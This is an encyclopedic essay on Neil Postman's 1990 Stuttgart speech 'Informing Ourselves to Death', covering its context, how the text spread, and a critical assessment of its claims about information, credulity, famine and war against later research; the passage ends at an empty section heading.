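# Neil Postman's 1990 speech "Informing Ourselves to Death"

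## The speaker, the audience and the text

*Informing Ourselves to Death* is a speech that the American media critic Neil Postman gave to a meeting of German computer scientists in Stuttgart on 11 October 1990. Postman argued that the troubles that hurt people most, from war and famine to divorce, do not come from a lack of information, so machines that supply more of it will not cure them. He bluntly told his audience, who worked on such machines for a living, that this work was a "monumental and dangerous waste of human talent and energy". The text fills eight printed pages and has circulated on the internet since at least January 1994.

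Postman (1931–2003) was a scholar of education, not of computing. He earned his doctorate at Columbia University's Teachers College in 1958, joined New York University the next year and was still chairing a department there in 2002. In 1971 he founded a graduate programme there in media ecology, the study of how the means of communication shape what people think, feel and value. Media ecologists are less interested in the content of a particular television programme than in how a country changes when it gets most of its news from television.

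That was roughly the subject of his best-known book, *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), in which he argued that television turns politics, news and other serious matters into entertainment. The book grew out of his opening speech at the Frankfurt Book Fair, according to the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *The media as machinery of mass stupidity*. German readers had been arguing about him since 1983, when an earlier book on childhood came out in translation. His fame in Germany probably explains why a computing society there wanted to hear from a New York professor who, by his own account, knew about as much about computers as the average person.

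In the 1985 book Postman also coined the term "information–action ratio" for the relation between what people learn and what they can do about it. His main example was the telegraph. He argued that before it, most news was local, and people could act on enough of it to feel that they controlled some of what happened to them. The telegraph carried scraps of news over long distances, and newspapers filled up with faraway wars, crashes, fires and, in an example he borrowed from Thoreau's *Walden*, the whooping cough of a Princess Adelaide. This raised the ratio of information to action, because readers got more news without gaining more ways to act on it. The ratio is a way of thinking about news rather than a measurement, since action has no unit. The 1990 speech does not use the term, but it does include the idea: "The tie between information and action has been severed," Postman told the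 computer scientists in Stuttgart.

### The conference in Stuttgart

Postman spoke at the 20th annual conference of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (German Informatics Society), held from 8 to 12 October 1990. The conference theme, also the title of the 1990 proceedings, was *Informatik auf dem Weg zum Anwender* ("Informatics on its way to the user"). Most of the programme covered practical uses of computers, including production planning, hospital records, expert systems for banks, tutoring software and computer animation. Postman said he had read the descriptions of the talks and "found each one more mysterious than the next".

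Postman is not in the contents list of the two-volume proceedings, but this is weak evidence that he didn't speak at the conference, because the first volume, *GI – 20. Jahrestagung I*, edited by A. Reuter (1990), was published on 2 October, nine days before his speech. The evidence that he did is a short header on the text of the speech, which gives a date, city and host that all match the conference. According to the header, IBM's German subsidiary was the sponsor, but the wording doesn't make clear whether IBM paid for the talk or for the meeting.

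The organisers gave two sessions to the effects of computers on society. These included papers on mathematical models that make decisions seem more rational than they are and on how to design decent jobs around computers. One speaker, from the University of Karlsruhe, argued that society needed new theories of knowledge to cope with its growing volume of information. This concern was close to Postman's own topic, and the speaker's references included two of his books.

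### The bargain and the clock

Postman discussed technology in general before turning to computers. He said technological change is always a Faustian bargain, after the scholar of German legend who trades his soul for knowledge. In his words, "Technology giveth and technology taketh away, and not always in equal measure." His first example was the printing press. In his account, printing encouraged the modern idea of the individual but destroyed the medieval sense of community. It created prose but turned poetry into a pastime for an elite. It made modern science possible but reduced religious feeling to superstition, and it helped the nation-state to grow but made patriotism sordid or even murderous.

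He offered no evidence for these entries, and historians would dispute several of them. But his general claim, that a new technology is "never one-sided," is nearly impossible to refute, because it is hard to imagine a technology with no disadvantages for anyone, and you can't use it to judge whether a given machine is worth having. Postman allowed that some technologies create more than they destroy. He wanted computer scientists to list the losses as well as the gains, and he thought they had hardly begun on the losses.

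A little later in the speech, Postman used the clock as an example of an invention whose makers did not foresee its effects, since it was built for religious devotion and became the machine most useful to people who wanted to make money. In his account, Benedictine monks invented the mechanical clock in the 12th and 13th centuries to keep their seven daily periods of devotion regular, which it did. By the middle of the 14th century, it had spread beyond the monasteries and was regulating the days of workmen and merchants. He argued that the clock led to regular working hours, standardized products and finally capitalism, which he thought "quite impossible" without it.

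Postman's story about the clock is a good one, but he named no historian for any part of it. It combines three claims, any of which could be wrong on its own: that the first makers were Benedictines, that clocks spread from monasteries to towns rather than starting in both, and that capitalism would have been impossible without them. He gave one sentence to the last claim, a guess about centuries of economic history. It would be unwise to rely much on these details. His broader point, that inventors often fail to foresee what their inventions will do, needs far less evidence. He also supported it with the example of Johann Gutenberg, a devout Christian who, Postman said, expected his press to serve the Roman Church and instead helped to break its monopoly.

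*The Prediction is that People Forget*, posted on the blog Quiet Babylon 18 years after the speech, pointed out that Postman had used the clock to explain how inventions surprise everyone, then saw benefits from computers only for large institutions. The blogger, who could by then make films and publish from a laptop, was glad Postman had been wrong. The criticism is partly fair. Most of what Postman said about institutions described 1990 rather than predicting the future, but he gave no hint that the surprises might benefit ordinary people, and his own theory should have made him expect that some would.

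Between discussing the printing press and the clock, Postman had also divided people into winners and losers from computing. After Gutenberg, he described a prank in which he told colleagues about absurd scientific findings and found that most of them believed him. He blamed their credulity on the loss of a shared world-view, and argued that too much information, a problem that began with printing, had made things worse. He then asked his audience whether a lack of information had caused Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, famine in Ethiopia or the breakdown of a marriage. He ended by citing a cartoon possum, Thoreau, Goethe, Socrates and the prophet Micah.

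### Was Weizenbaum the only one?

Early in the speech, Postman told his audience of computer professionals that he had heard many experts in their field talk about the advantages of computers, but that only one, Joseph Weizenbaum, had ever spoken "seriously and comprehensively" about the disadvantages. This made him wonder "if the profession is hiding something important".

Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. He became a critic of his own field, most fully in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He was still criticizing it in February 1990, the year of Postman's speech, when he gave a lecture in Klagenfurt, Austria, titled *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage*, or "Artificial intelligence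 as the final solution to the human question". Weizenbaum, who had left Nazi Germany as a boy, knowingly used the Nazis' language.

Nobody can check what Postman had heard, but his remark was unfair to the profession, as David Parnas shows. Parnas, a software engineer then at Queen's University in Ontario, was an invited speaker at the same conference in Stuttgart, there to talk about software specifications. He had become famous five years earlier for resigning from a panel on the computing needed for the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The initiative's office had asked him to join in May 1985, at $1,000 a day, as Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*. He resigned on 28 June and sent with his letter eight short essays on why nobody could trust the software, which he published that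 December in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

Parnas's main reason concerned testing. Engineers come to trust large programs by running them under real conditions, finding the faults and repairing them. For this system, the real conditions were a nuclear attack. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (New York Times, 1985) reported his view that the network of battle computers could never be realistically tested, so nobody could assume that it would work when the missiles came. He told a congressional committee much the same in December, according to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985). Others thought he had given up too soon on a concept that was still taking shape. They told the Los Angeles Times, for *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, that the panel's whole purpose was to explore such problems and try to solve them. The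 United States never built the system, so its software never faced the nuclear attack that Parnas said would be its first real test.

Parnas also had a moral reason. He believed that the public was being misled and did not want to take part in what he regarded as a fraud, as he explained to Peace Magazine in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987). "The geniuses of computer technology will give us Star Wars," Postman predicted in his speech, "and tell us that is the answer to nuclear war." This line is rather awkward because Parnas, the computer scientist best known for telling the government the opposite, was on the same conference programme.

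Parnas was one of many critics within computing. Computer scientists at Berkeley circulated a *Statement on Star Wars* (1985) whose signers refused to apply for or accept the programme's money because, they said, it would feed the arms race. The newsletter of an American association, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, was already in its third volume by the fall of 1985, when it carried a report on an MIT debate about Star Wars computing. Jacky lists the report in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. In Germany, the computer scientist Karl Steinbuch had come even closer to Postman's theme in his 1978 book *Maßlos informiert* ("Informed beyond measure"), which has the subtitle "The expropriation of our thinking" and a section on the "scandal" of how society produces information.

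The word "comprehensively" makes Postman's claim partly defensible. Parnas and the Berkeley signers objected to one weapons programme, and a person can think Star Wars a disaster while still thinking computers in general are a blessing. Few of these critics asked, as Weizenbaum did, what computers do to a whole culture. But the profession was not hiding its doubts, since newspapers reported a resignation over them.

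### How the text spread

The speech gained much of its readership through a reply to Al Gore. In January 1994 the moderator of TELECOM Digest, an internet newsletter about telephone networks, sent his subscribers a speech in which Gore, then vice-president, promoted the "information superhighway". Bill Pfeiffer, who edited a journal about radio, answered on 18 January with the full text of Postman's talk, under the subject line "Rebuttle (of sorts) to Gore's Speech". The moderator republished it in June 2005, adding that Postman had been "right on the mark" about a network that hardly anyone was using in 1990.

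Other copies followed, including one at the University of Oregon that Merkle (1999) pointed out to fellow members of an academic mailing list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, kept one in its archive under "Criticisms". Elon University added several passages from the speech to a database of early predictions about the internet. One was the line about the Faustian bargain, although it is not really a prediction. In 2013, ten years after Postman's death, the speech became the opening chapter of *The Nature of Technology*, a collection for teachers.

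The book chapter is probably not independent of the online copies, although it looks like the most authoritative version. Its endnote repeats their header almost word for word and gives the Electronic Frontier Foundation's web address. The texts differ only slightly. For example, the 1994 posting has "we don't know to use it", and the book adds the missing "how". All these copies seem to come from a single electronic file, but it is unclear whether that file was the script Postman brought or a transcript of what he said.

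No German version of the speech has turned up. German readers could find his case against technology in 1992 in *Das Technopol*, the translation of his next book on the subject. *Die Subjektivierung der Technik*, a review from the same year, warned that people who knew his earlier work would learn little from the book. No report has turned up of how the Stuttgart audience took the speech, or of whether Parnas was there to hear the line about Star Wars.

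## Why more information can mean less understanding

Postman argues that more information can leave people understanding the world less, although they normally gather it to cope better. In his account, people today have no shared world-view, meaning an ordered picture of the world they could use to judge which claims are credible and which facts matter. As a result, almost no claim seems impossible to them. Meanwhile, the printing press, the telegraph, the photograph and the computer have multiplied the claims that reach them. Most of this information is unrelated to anything they could act on, a complaint he had made earlier with his "information–action ratio". The defences that once kept useless information out, which he calls an "information immune system", have stopped working.

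In Postman's argument, a world-view lets people reject false claims and ignore true claims that don't matter to them. The evidence mostly goes against him on rejecting false claims, but is more favorable to him on ignoring irrelevant ones.

### The éclair study

Postman's only evidence that people will believe almost anything was a prank he had played on his colleagues for several years. In the morning he would ask a colleague who didn't seem to have a copy of the New York Times whether they had read it. If they hadn't, he told them about a fascinating article on page 23, describing a study he had made up. In one version, Harvard researchers had found that the best way to lose weight was to eat a normal diet plus chocolate éclairs six times a day, because éclairs contain a nutrient, "encomial dioxin", that uses up calories. In another, which he saved for health-conscious colleagues, scientists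 at the University of Stuttgart had tested more than 1,200 people over five years and found that the more they jogged, the less intelligent they became.

Postman reported that most people "will believe or at least not disbelieve" such stories, unless he had tried the trick on them before. Some asked if it was really possible or where the study was done, and some thought they had heard something like it. He got roughly the same results with people who weren't professors.

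Postman didn't say how many people he tested or how many believed him, and he reported no comparison group. His phrase "at least not disbelieve" also includes many different reactions. Someone who answers "Really? Is that possible?" may just be polite, and someone who asks where the study was done is being careful. Even sincere belief would have been fairly reasonable, because Postman cited a newspaper, a page number and a famous university, and had no obvious reason to lie. Anyone who refused to believe reports like that would reject many true ones to avoid an occasional prank.

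To blame people's credulity on a missing world-view, Postman needed to compare people who had one with people who didn't. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes an experiment that comes a little closer to that comparison. People around the world read profound-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a guru, and they found the scientist's more profound. The difference was largest among atheists, while religious participants tended to find meaning in both. Finding a statement profound is different from believing that éclairs make you thin, but the result is still awkward for Postman, who thought that people with a settled picture of the world were harder to fool. It fits better with an explanation he borrowed from George Orwell before offering his own, that people now trust science the way medieval people trusted religion.

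Psychologists have since tested credulity on a much larger scale. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments from 67 articles, in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated real headlines. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. When they erred, they leaned slightly towards doubting true news rather than believing false news. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found that people in 31 American experiments correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people ranked a true claim above a false one 76% of the time, and 80% after a briefing on the strategies behind misinformation.

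Participants still accepted about a third of the false headlines, but they would have accepted half by guessing. If people had no reason to disbelieve anything, as Postman said of his contemporaries, they should do about as well as guessing.

These experiments probably overstate how well people would do against a prank like Postman's. The researchers asked participants to judge accuracy, which puts people on their guard, and took most of the false headlines from fact-checking websites. Pfänder and Altay note that in three American studies that used fresh headlines from news outlets, people did worse and erred towards believing what they read. In conversation, people are no better than chance at spotting lies, and by default they accept what others tell them, perhaps because most of it is true. So Postman's colleagues may well have believed his claim about the éclairs, but more likely because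 a colleague told them than for the reason he gave.

### Two decks of cards

Postman explained the prank with an analogy. If you turn over the cards of a brand-new deck and get the ace through the nine of spades, you expect the ten, and a three of diamonds would astonish you. If someone has shuffled the deck twenty times, you expect no card in particular, so no card surprises you. He compared the medieval view of the world to the new deck and ours to the shuffled one.

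Some arithmetic, which is not Postman's, shows what is odd about this. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, measured the information in an event by how improbable it was. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. If you know the order of a new deck, the next card has probability 1 and carries 0 bits. The first card of a well-shuffled deck has probability 1/52 and carries log₂(52), or about 5.7 bits. The whole shuffled deck carries log₂(52!), or about 226 bits, while the new deck carries none. By Shannon's measure, the shuffled deck carries as much information as a deck can, yet no card in it contradicts anything you expected.

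Postman's complaint is roughly that a person can take in an enormous amount of information without meeting anything that makes them think again. Stating this clearly requires separating the quantity of information from its meaning. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. His bits measure how much capacity a message needs, and a page of random letters needs more than a page of Goethe.

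Postman used "information" in two senses and never defined it. When he counted junk mail and television sets, he meant volume, measured in objects rather than bits. When he told the computer scientists that information no longer helps the average person solve problems, he meant something more like useful knowledge. The speech is persuasive partly because it shifts between these two senses.

Suppose you thought there was one chance in a million that the three of diamonds would follow the nine of spades. Its appearance would then carry log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, of information, more than three times as much as the first card of the shuffled deck. So firm expectations make a rare exception very informative, as long as the person who holds them is willing to notice it. This is probably the analogy's best argument for world-views, although it seems to describe good science better than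 medieval theology.

But firm expectations are of little use if they are wrong. Someone who calls out the cards of a shuffled deck in factory order will get, on average, one out of 52 right. Postman's analogy assumes that the medieval deck really was in order.

### Angels, pins and 4004 BC

Postman said that medieval people could make perfect sense of the ideas that the world began at 9 a.m. on 23 October 4004 BC and that 10,000 angels could dance on the head of a pin. Neither idea appears to be medieval.

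The Creation date comes from James Ussher, the Protestant Archbishop of Armagh in Ireland, who published it in 1650, about two centuries after Gutenberg. Ussher had time begin on the evening before. The nine o'clock hour came from another 17th-century scholar, John Lightfoot, and later writers combined the two, as Pogge explains in *James Ussher's Date of the Creation*. Postman blamed the astronomers Galileo and Kepler for starting to break down the medieval picture of the world. Yet Ussher probably used Kepler's astronomical tables to fix the day, and Kepler proposed his own creation date, 3992 BC. Medieval scholars also believed in a young world, and the English monk Bede put its beginning at 3952 BC. But scholars were still confidently dating the Creation long after the printing press and the telescope had, in Postman's account, undone the old order.

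Nobody has found the question about angels in that form in a medieval text. In 1619, an English priest, William Sclater, mocked medieval philosophers for asking how many angels might sit on a needle's point, possibly to make a pun on "needless point". A 14th-century mystical text comes close, describing a thousand souls on the point of a needle in heaven. Around 1270, Thomas Aquinas asked whether several angels could be in the same place, and answered no.

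Postman also said that priests deduced a coherent account of the world "from a handful of principles". But in about 1121 the philosopher Peter Abelard collected 158 questions on which Church authorities seemed to contradict one another, and he left the contradictions unresolved, perhaps as an exercise for students. Abelard and his readers did agree on whose opinions counted, which is a large part of what Postman meant by a shared world-view. So his contrast between the medieval and modern worlds may be partly right, even though his examples are wrong. He had no evidence, however, that medieval people were harder to fool.

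Postman claimed that medieval beliefs made sense to the people who held them, not that they were true. It isn't obvious why anyone should want beliefs that make sense but may be false. If people judge each claim by whether it fits their picture of the world, and that picture is false, they will accept false claims and reject true ones.

Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of headlines that went against their own politics, by 0.78 standard deviations, but no better at telling the true ones from the false. Their convictions seem to have made them doubt true and false news alike. Unlike someone looking at Postman's shuffled deck, these people had expectations, and some headlines clashed with them. Republicans and Democrats have different expectations, so Postman could be right that Americans share no single world-view, but it doesn't follow that nothing strikes them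 as unbelievable.

Postman's best answer was his essay *Science and the Story that We Need* (First Things, 1997). He argued that people need large shared stories to tell them what they need to know and "especially what we do not need to know". He wanted people to keep both the religious story and the scientific one, and to read each as a limited human account. He did not want the Middle Ages back, and wrote that "we cannot go back to simpler times and simpler tales". He warned that reading scripture as universal truth ends in "Inquisition, Jihad, Holocaust", and that reading science the same way ends in enslavement to technology.

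This answer is humane, but people who hold a story that loosely can't use it to rule out many claims. It won't protect them from the éclair study. For that they need to know roughly what is in an éclair, which is more information rather than a grander story. But a loosely held story can still help people decide what to care about, and that may be more useful to a person with too much to read.

### The flood

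Postman listed American figures, without sources, to show how much there was to read. The country had 260,000 billboards and 11,520 newspapers, and its people received over 60 billion pieces of junk mail a year. For a population of about 250 million, that comes to roughly 240 pieces each, or less than one a day. Americans also took 41 million photographs a day, about one for every six people. National totals make the volume seem worse than it felt to any one person, and they measure what people produced rather than what they paid attention to.

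In Postman's account, the flood of information began with printing, and printers had produced more than eight million books within 50 years of Gutenberg's invention. In *Technopoly* (1992), he added that people had found ways to cope. Printers began to number pages, which made better indexes possible. The number of schools in England grew from 34 in 1480 to 444 in 1660, and he thought this was partly because a curriculum is a way to decide what to leave out.

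Postman spoke of an information immune system, in which schools and other institutions "destroy" unwanted information much as the body destroys unwanted cells. He thought this system broke down as technology increased the supply of information. The added information strains the existing controls, so society adds new ones. When the new controls are themselves technical, they produce still more information, until the supply is beyond control and people lose their sense of purpose. He told his Stuttgart audience that the result was "a kind of cultural AIDS".

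The immune system metaphor doesn't address who decides which information is unwanted. People disagree about that, and a censor destroys unwanted information too. Immune systems can also overreact, and people may be rejecting too much information rather than too little. Since most of the news people see is true, Pfänder and Altay suspect that rejecting reliable news may do more harm than believing false news. The Reuters Institute (2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found trust in news at its lowest since its measurements began in 2015.

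### What a filter is for

An obvious objection is that people have help choosing what to read. They start with a newspaper they know, a friend's recommendation, a specialist site or a search engine, so the average page they read is far better than the average page that exists. On this view, the total amount of information hardly matters. Postman couldn't have been expected to foresee modern search engines in 1990, but editors and librarians were already doing similar work. His point that technical filters add to the supply of information doesn't do much to answer the objection, because an index adds only slightly to the total and greatly reduces how much a reader has to look through.

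Postman's better reply is that a filter needs a purpose. A search engine can find good pages on divorce law, but it can't determine whether someone should read them or talk to their spouse. When people open a feed without a purpose, the company that runs it has to choose one for them, which may simply be to keep them there.

Research on shopping gives this reply some support. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) recounts that consumer psychologists proposed in the 1970s that more information improves people's decisions up to a point, then makes them worse. A later meta-analysis found that people who were surer of their preferences suffered less from overload. But people don't need a theory of the universe to know what they want from a washing machine. Postman also leaves out the range in which more information improves decisions.

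Szegőfi, Altay and Heintz (2026) ran the most direct recent test of a flood of inaccurate information in *'Flooding' using disinformation*. They showed 2,607 Americans an imitation social media feed about either sunscreen or genetically modified food. Some people saw one accurate post and one inaccurate post, while others saw one accurate post and five inaccurate ones. The accurate posts came from relevant experts, such as dermatologists, and the inaccurate ones from people such as lifestyle coaches. Everyone then rated an accurate post and an inaccurate one on a seven-point scale, with "I don't know" in the middle.

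People who saw the flood found it harder to work out what was going on, by about half a point for sunscreen and a fifth of a point for modified food. With sunscreen, they also rated the accurate post about 0.2 points lower and the inaccurate one about 0.2 points higher, moving both ratings closer to "I don't know". Neither rating changed significantly for modified food.

This is decent evidence for a mild version of Postman's claim, that a few extra posts can leave people more confused. It is weaker evidence that people flooded with information will believe anything, since the ratings moved towards uncertainty rather than firm belief in falsehoods. It also doesn't show whether the number of posts caused the confusion, because the flood raised both the number of posts and the share of false ones, and Szegőfi and colleagues did not try adding four accurate posts instead.

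## What problem computers solve, and whose

In Stuttgart in 1990, Postman asked an audience of computer scientists to whom the computer would "give greater power and freedom", and whose power and freedom it would reduce. He also asked whether a lack of information explained a list of miseries, starting with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. People often remember his criticism of technology for a milder wording from several years later: what problem does this solve, and whose problem is it?

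### How the questions got their wording

Postman came close to the familiar wording in *Technopoly* (1992), where he complained that when you ask enthusiasts "What problem does the information solve?", they usually reply with the problem of how to produce, store and distribute more information. But he was asking about information, not about technologies in general. He used neither of the familiar questions when he discussed the book on the American channel C-SPAN that August, nor in a radio interview the next January, Social Thought's *Neil Postman, 1/93* (1993).

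Postman (1993) asked the "what problem" question in *Of Luddites, Learning, and Life*, an essay for teachers from late that year. He described asking a salesman who was trying to sell him a Honda Accord with cruise control, "What is the problem to which cruise control is the answer?" The salesman said it was the problem of keeping your foot on the gas. Postman had been driving for 35 years and had never minded doing that. Later in the essay he asked the same question about the "information superhighway" and said he had not yet heard a satisfactory answer.

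The earliest dated use found so far of the two questions together is on an American television news programme, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, on 25 July 1995. Postman said that people who meet a new technology should ask, "What is the problem to which this technology is a solution?" and then, "Whose problem is it actually?" He also wanted them to ask what new problems the solution would create. He told the Honda story again and said he had bought the car about six months earlier, which can't be right if he had already written about it in 1993. He probably told the story to audiences in between, so an earlier recording of the two questions may well exist.

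Postman later expanded the list. ASCD's *Centuries of Learning* (1997), a report on a talk he gave to educators that September, lists the pair first among six questions. The others include which people and institutions a solution might seriously harm, and who gains political power from it. By September 1999 the list had become the subject of a talk titled *Six Questions Everyone Should Ask About Technology* (Postman, 1999), and he published it the same year in his book *Building a Bridge to the Eighteenth Century*. Grandparents of Media Literacy, a website on the history of that field, counts the pair among his "trademark questions".

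The cruise control story shows why Postman needed both questions. He had no trouble keeping his foot on the gas, but a driver with a bad knee might. In *Why Do We Need the Computers?*, an April 1997 article in The Christian Science Monitor, he asked whether a technology solved "some problem for me", and saw no reason to let it into his life if it didn't. But he called this question narrow and thought it evaded a more fundamental issue. The test is sensible for a man buying a car, but it is a poor way to judge a technology on everybody's behalf, as Postman was doing with computers in 1990.

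### Causes and cures

Postman argued that people build computers to get more information, faster and in a more usable form, but that what makes people most miserable has nothing to do with a lack of such information. Computers therefore can't relieve the misery, he reasoned, and they distract people from whatever could. To support the claim about misery, he asked whether a lack of information caused the invasion of Kuwait, starvation in Ethiopia, divorce, racism in South Africa, crime in New York or mental breakdowns. He told his audience they would have to concede that it did not.

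Even if they did concede it, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because information can help end a problem that a lack of information didn't cause. Aspirin relieves headaches, for example, even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.

After the television interview, the programme ran an online forum, *Neil Postman Ponders High Tech* (1996), where a viewer, John Robert Boynton, took up Postman's remark that children in Somalia were not starving for lack of information. Boynton blamed the hunger on armed factions inside the country and weak political will outside it, so he more or less agreed with Postman about the cause. But he asked whether the internet might help people organize and do something about the hunger.

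Postman could have used "because of" in a stronger sense, to mean that no extra information would have prevented the war, the famine or the divorce. His argument needs this sense, and his conclusion follows much more easily from it, but "no" is the obvious answer to his questions only in the weaker sense. I would be surprised to hear that a couple divorced for lack of data, yet finding out that a husband's rages come from a treatable illness could save a marriage.

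He made the same mistake about the environment. In the mid-1990s he told Clark, in *Home Alone with Technology*, that more information would not solve the depletion of the ozone layer. The example weakens his argument, because nobody knew about the hole over Antarctica until Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported it in *Nature* in 1985, from years of measurements at British research stations. Two years later, governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Ignorance didn't cause the damage, but without the measurements governments would have had much less reason to hurry.

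### Famine in Ethiopia

Famine looks like one of Postman's better cases. In *Technopoly* he narrowed the question and asked whether people starve for lack of information about how to grow food. The Indian economist Amartya Sen had already given good reasons to say no in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He found that Ethiopia as a whole produced nearly its normal amount of food in 1973, when famine struck the province of Wollo. Drought had made people there too poor to buy food from elsewhere, and some food even left the province.

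Information other than farming advice also matters in a famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen argued that no major famine had ever occurred in a working democracy with a reasonably free press. A government can learn from newspapers where people are going hungry, and the coverage also puts pressure on it to act. Sen's example of a famine without a free press was China's, from 1958 to 1961. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, nobody could contradict them in print, and the central government came to believe it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did. A lack of accurate information was clearly one cause of that famine, though not the only one. Sen's general rule is harder to prove, since democracies differ from dictatorships in many ways besides press freedom.

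Ethiopia's next great famine, in 1984, supports Postman's argument better. By then the country had a relief commission with its own early-warning system, and in March the commission told foreign donors that about five million people were at risk. The donors distrusted the figures and the Marxist government that supplied them. The government was fighting rebels in the north and preparing to celebrate ten years in power. Large-scale help arrived only after the BBC showed film of the dying in October, seven months after the warning, and hundreds of thousands of people died.

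Still, the film was information too. Officials learned little from it, but it reached millions of voters who hadn't known, and they pressed their governments to act. This fits Boynton's point fairly well, and it is awkward for Postman, who thought television news gave people little they could act on.

The American government set up the Famine Early Warning System in 1985 in response to the famines of the mid-1980s. Its analysts combine satellite images of vegetation with rainfall records and food prices to predict where people will run short of food, which would be impractical without computers. So when Postman spoke in 1990, analysts were already using computers to get information about hunger in Ethiopia.

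In *Famine Early Warning and Response* (1995), Margaret Buchanan-Smith and Susanna Davies studied the food crises of 1990 and 1991 in five African countries, including Ethiopia. They found that famine warnings generally came in time but aid often didn't, because donors and governments had other priorities. The response was better in 2015 and 2016, when a severe drought left some ten million Ethiopians in need of emergency food. The government and donors acted fairly early, and there was no famine on the scale of 1984. Better roads, a national welfare programme and the absence of civil war must also have helped, so it is hard to say how much the forecasts contributed. Then war came to the northern region of Tigray. In June 2021 the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the scale that aid agencies use to grade hunger, put about 350,000 people there in its worst category, but far too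 little food reached them.

An early warning helps a government that wants to prevent a famine, but it is close to useless against one that is causing it. Postman was right that hunger is mostly a political problem, though wrong to infer that computers have nothing to do with solving it.

### Why states fight

War is almost the opposite case. The American political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), began with the puzzle of why states fight at all. War is expensive, so two states that could foresee its result should prefer to agree on something like it without fighting.

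Suppose that states A and B are quarrelling over territory worth 1, that A would win a war with probability *p*, and that fighting would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. On average, war would give A *p* − *a* and B 1 − *p* − *b*. Both would therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives A more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b*. Such a split exists as long as war costs something. For example, if *p* is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

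Suppose each side knows something about its own army that the other doesn't. A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.4. A will refuse anything below 0.7, and B will refuse to give up more than 0.5. No split satisfies both, so their lack of information leads them to fight. Fearon gave nearly as much weight to wars that happen because neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain later, even if both know all the facts.

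Iraq seems to fit the first explanation at least in part. In July 1990 American satellites photographed Iraqi troops gathering near the border with Kuwait, but many officials thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Saddam probably did not expect the response his invasion got. In October Postman asked whether a war between Iraq and the United States, if it came, would happen because of a lack of information. The war came in January, and it is reasonable to answer that a lack of information was part of the cause.

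Even when missing information leads to war, better computers would not necessarily prevent it. In Fearon's account, the states can't solve the problem by talking more, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and the other knows it. A faster telephone line would only carry the exaggerations faster. Satellite photographs are harder to fake, but they don't show what a state intends to do with its tanks. So Postman seems wrong that a lack of information doesn't cause wars, but his doubts about computers hold up better here than they did for famine.

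### What he conceded

Postman qualified his argument. In the speech he said that our worst troubles had nothing to do with "the sort of information made accessible by computers", and that it would be "fatuous" to warn against every use of a computer. A defender could say that no database would have contained Saddam's private calculations. In 1992 Postman wrote that "very few" problems arise from insufficient information, which allows that some do.

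Postman conceded more when people pressed him. At a 1995 journalism conference, transcribed in Nieman Reports (1995), the journalist Yossi Melman asked about using the new technology to get round censorship. Postman agreed that computers had "tremendous advantages" before he returned to their disadvantages. If Sen is right about the press, getting round censorship could matter a great deal to hungry people. In the 1996 forum, Postman allowed that the internet might well be a solution to the central control of information. When Clark described towns that used the internet to draw residents into local affairs, Postman said he would be the first person online to cheer if it worked.

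These concessions make Postman's view more believable, but they also change it. If a few serious problems come from a lack of information, and computers help with some others, then listing miseries is not enough to dismiss computing. A critic has to examine the particular problem and the particular machine, as Postman later told people to do.

Mike McCole, another viewer in *Neil Postman Ponders High Tech*, who had worked with computers for years, was blunter. He had never heard anyone suggest that computers would cure divorce or racism, and he suspected a straw man. Postman had told television viewers that "everyone" seemed to have this idea, and in Stuttgart he named nobody who held it. He was less open to this objection in the 1993 essay, where he argued against a specific author, Lewis Perelman, who thought new technology would make schools unnecessary.

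Postman's best argument for ignoring the supply of information was historical. People in the early 19th century had too little information, he said, and inventors solved that problem over about a hundred years from the 1840s, beginning with the telegraph and photography. In his view, anyone still working on it was only adding to the information glut. Postman should have asked whose problem had been solved. His argument is plausible for a professor in New York who gets the Times delivered, but much less so for a farmer in Wollo or the officials in Beijing who believed in the imaginary grain.

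### The wasted talent

Postman thought that computing wasted the talents of the people who worked on it as well as the public's attention. He asked his audience to imagine what those people might achieve in philosophy, theology, the arts, literature or education, and said we might learn from them why there are wars, hunger and mental illness. He returned to the point in the 1993 essay, where he called himself indifferent to computers and said that any hostility he had towards them was because they diverted talented people from more important issues. He complained to Clark that the country was short of playwrights, novelists and poets because "all they want to do is play on their computers".

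Postman has a fair point about opportunity cost, since a clever person who spends ten years on junk mail software can't spend them on anything else, and salaries are a bad guide to what is worth doing. But he gave no reason to think that good programmers would make good theologians, or that another thousand theologians would find out why there are wars.

Postman's own ending makes this harder to believe, because he said that the sages he quoted had all told us the same thing, and that his audience already knew it well enough. If so, the world in 1990 was short of neither information nor wisdom. Postman asked whether Iraq invaded Kuwait because of a lack of information. It is just as reasonable to ask whether Iraq invaded because of a lack of philosophers, and that question would count against moving computer scientists into philosophy as much as his counts against leaving them where they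 were.

### Winners and losers

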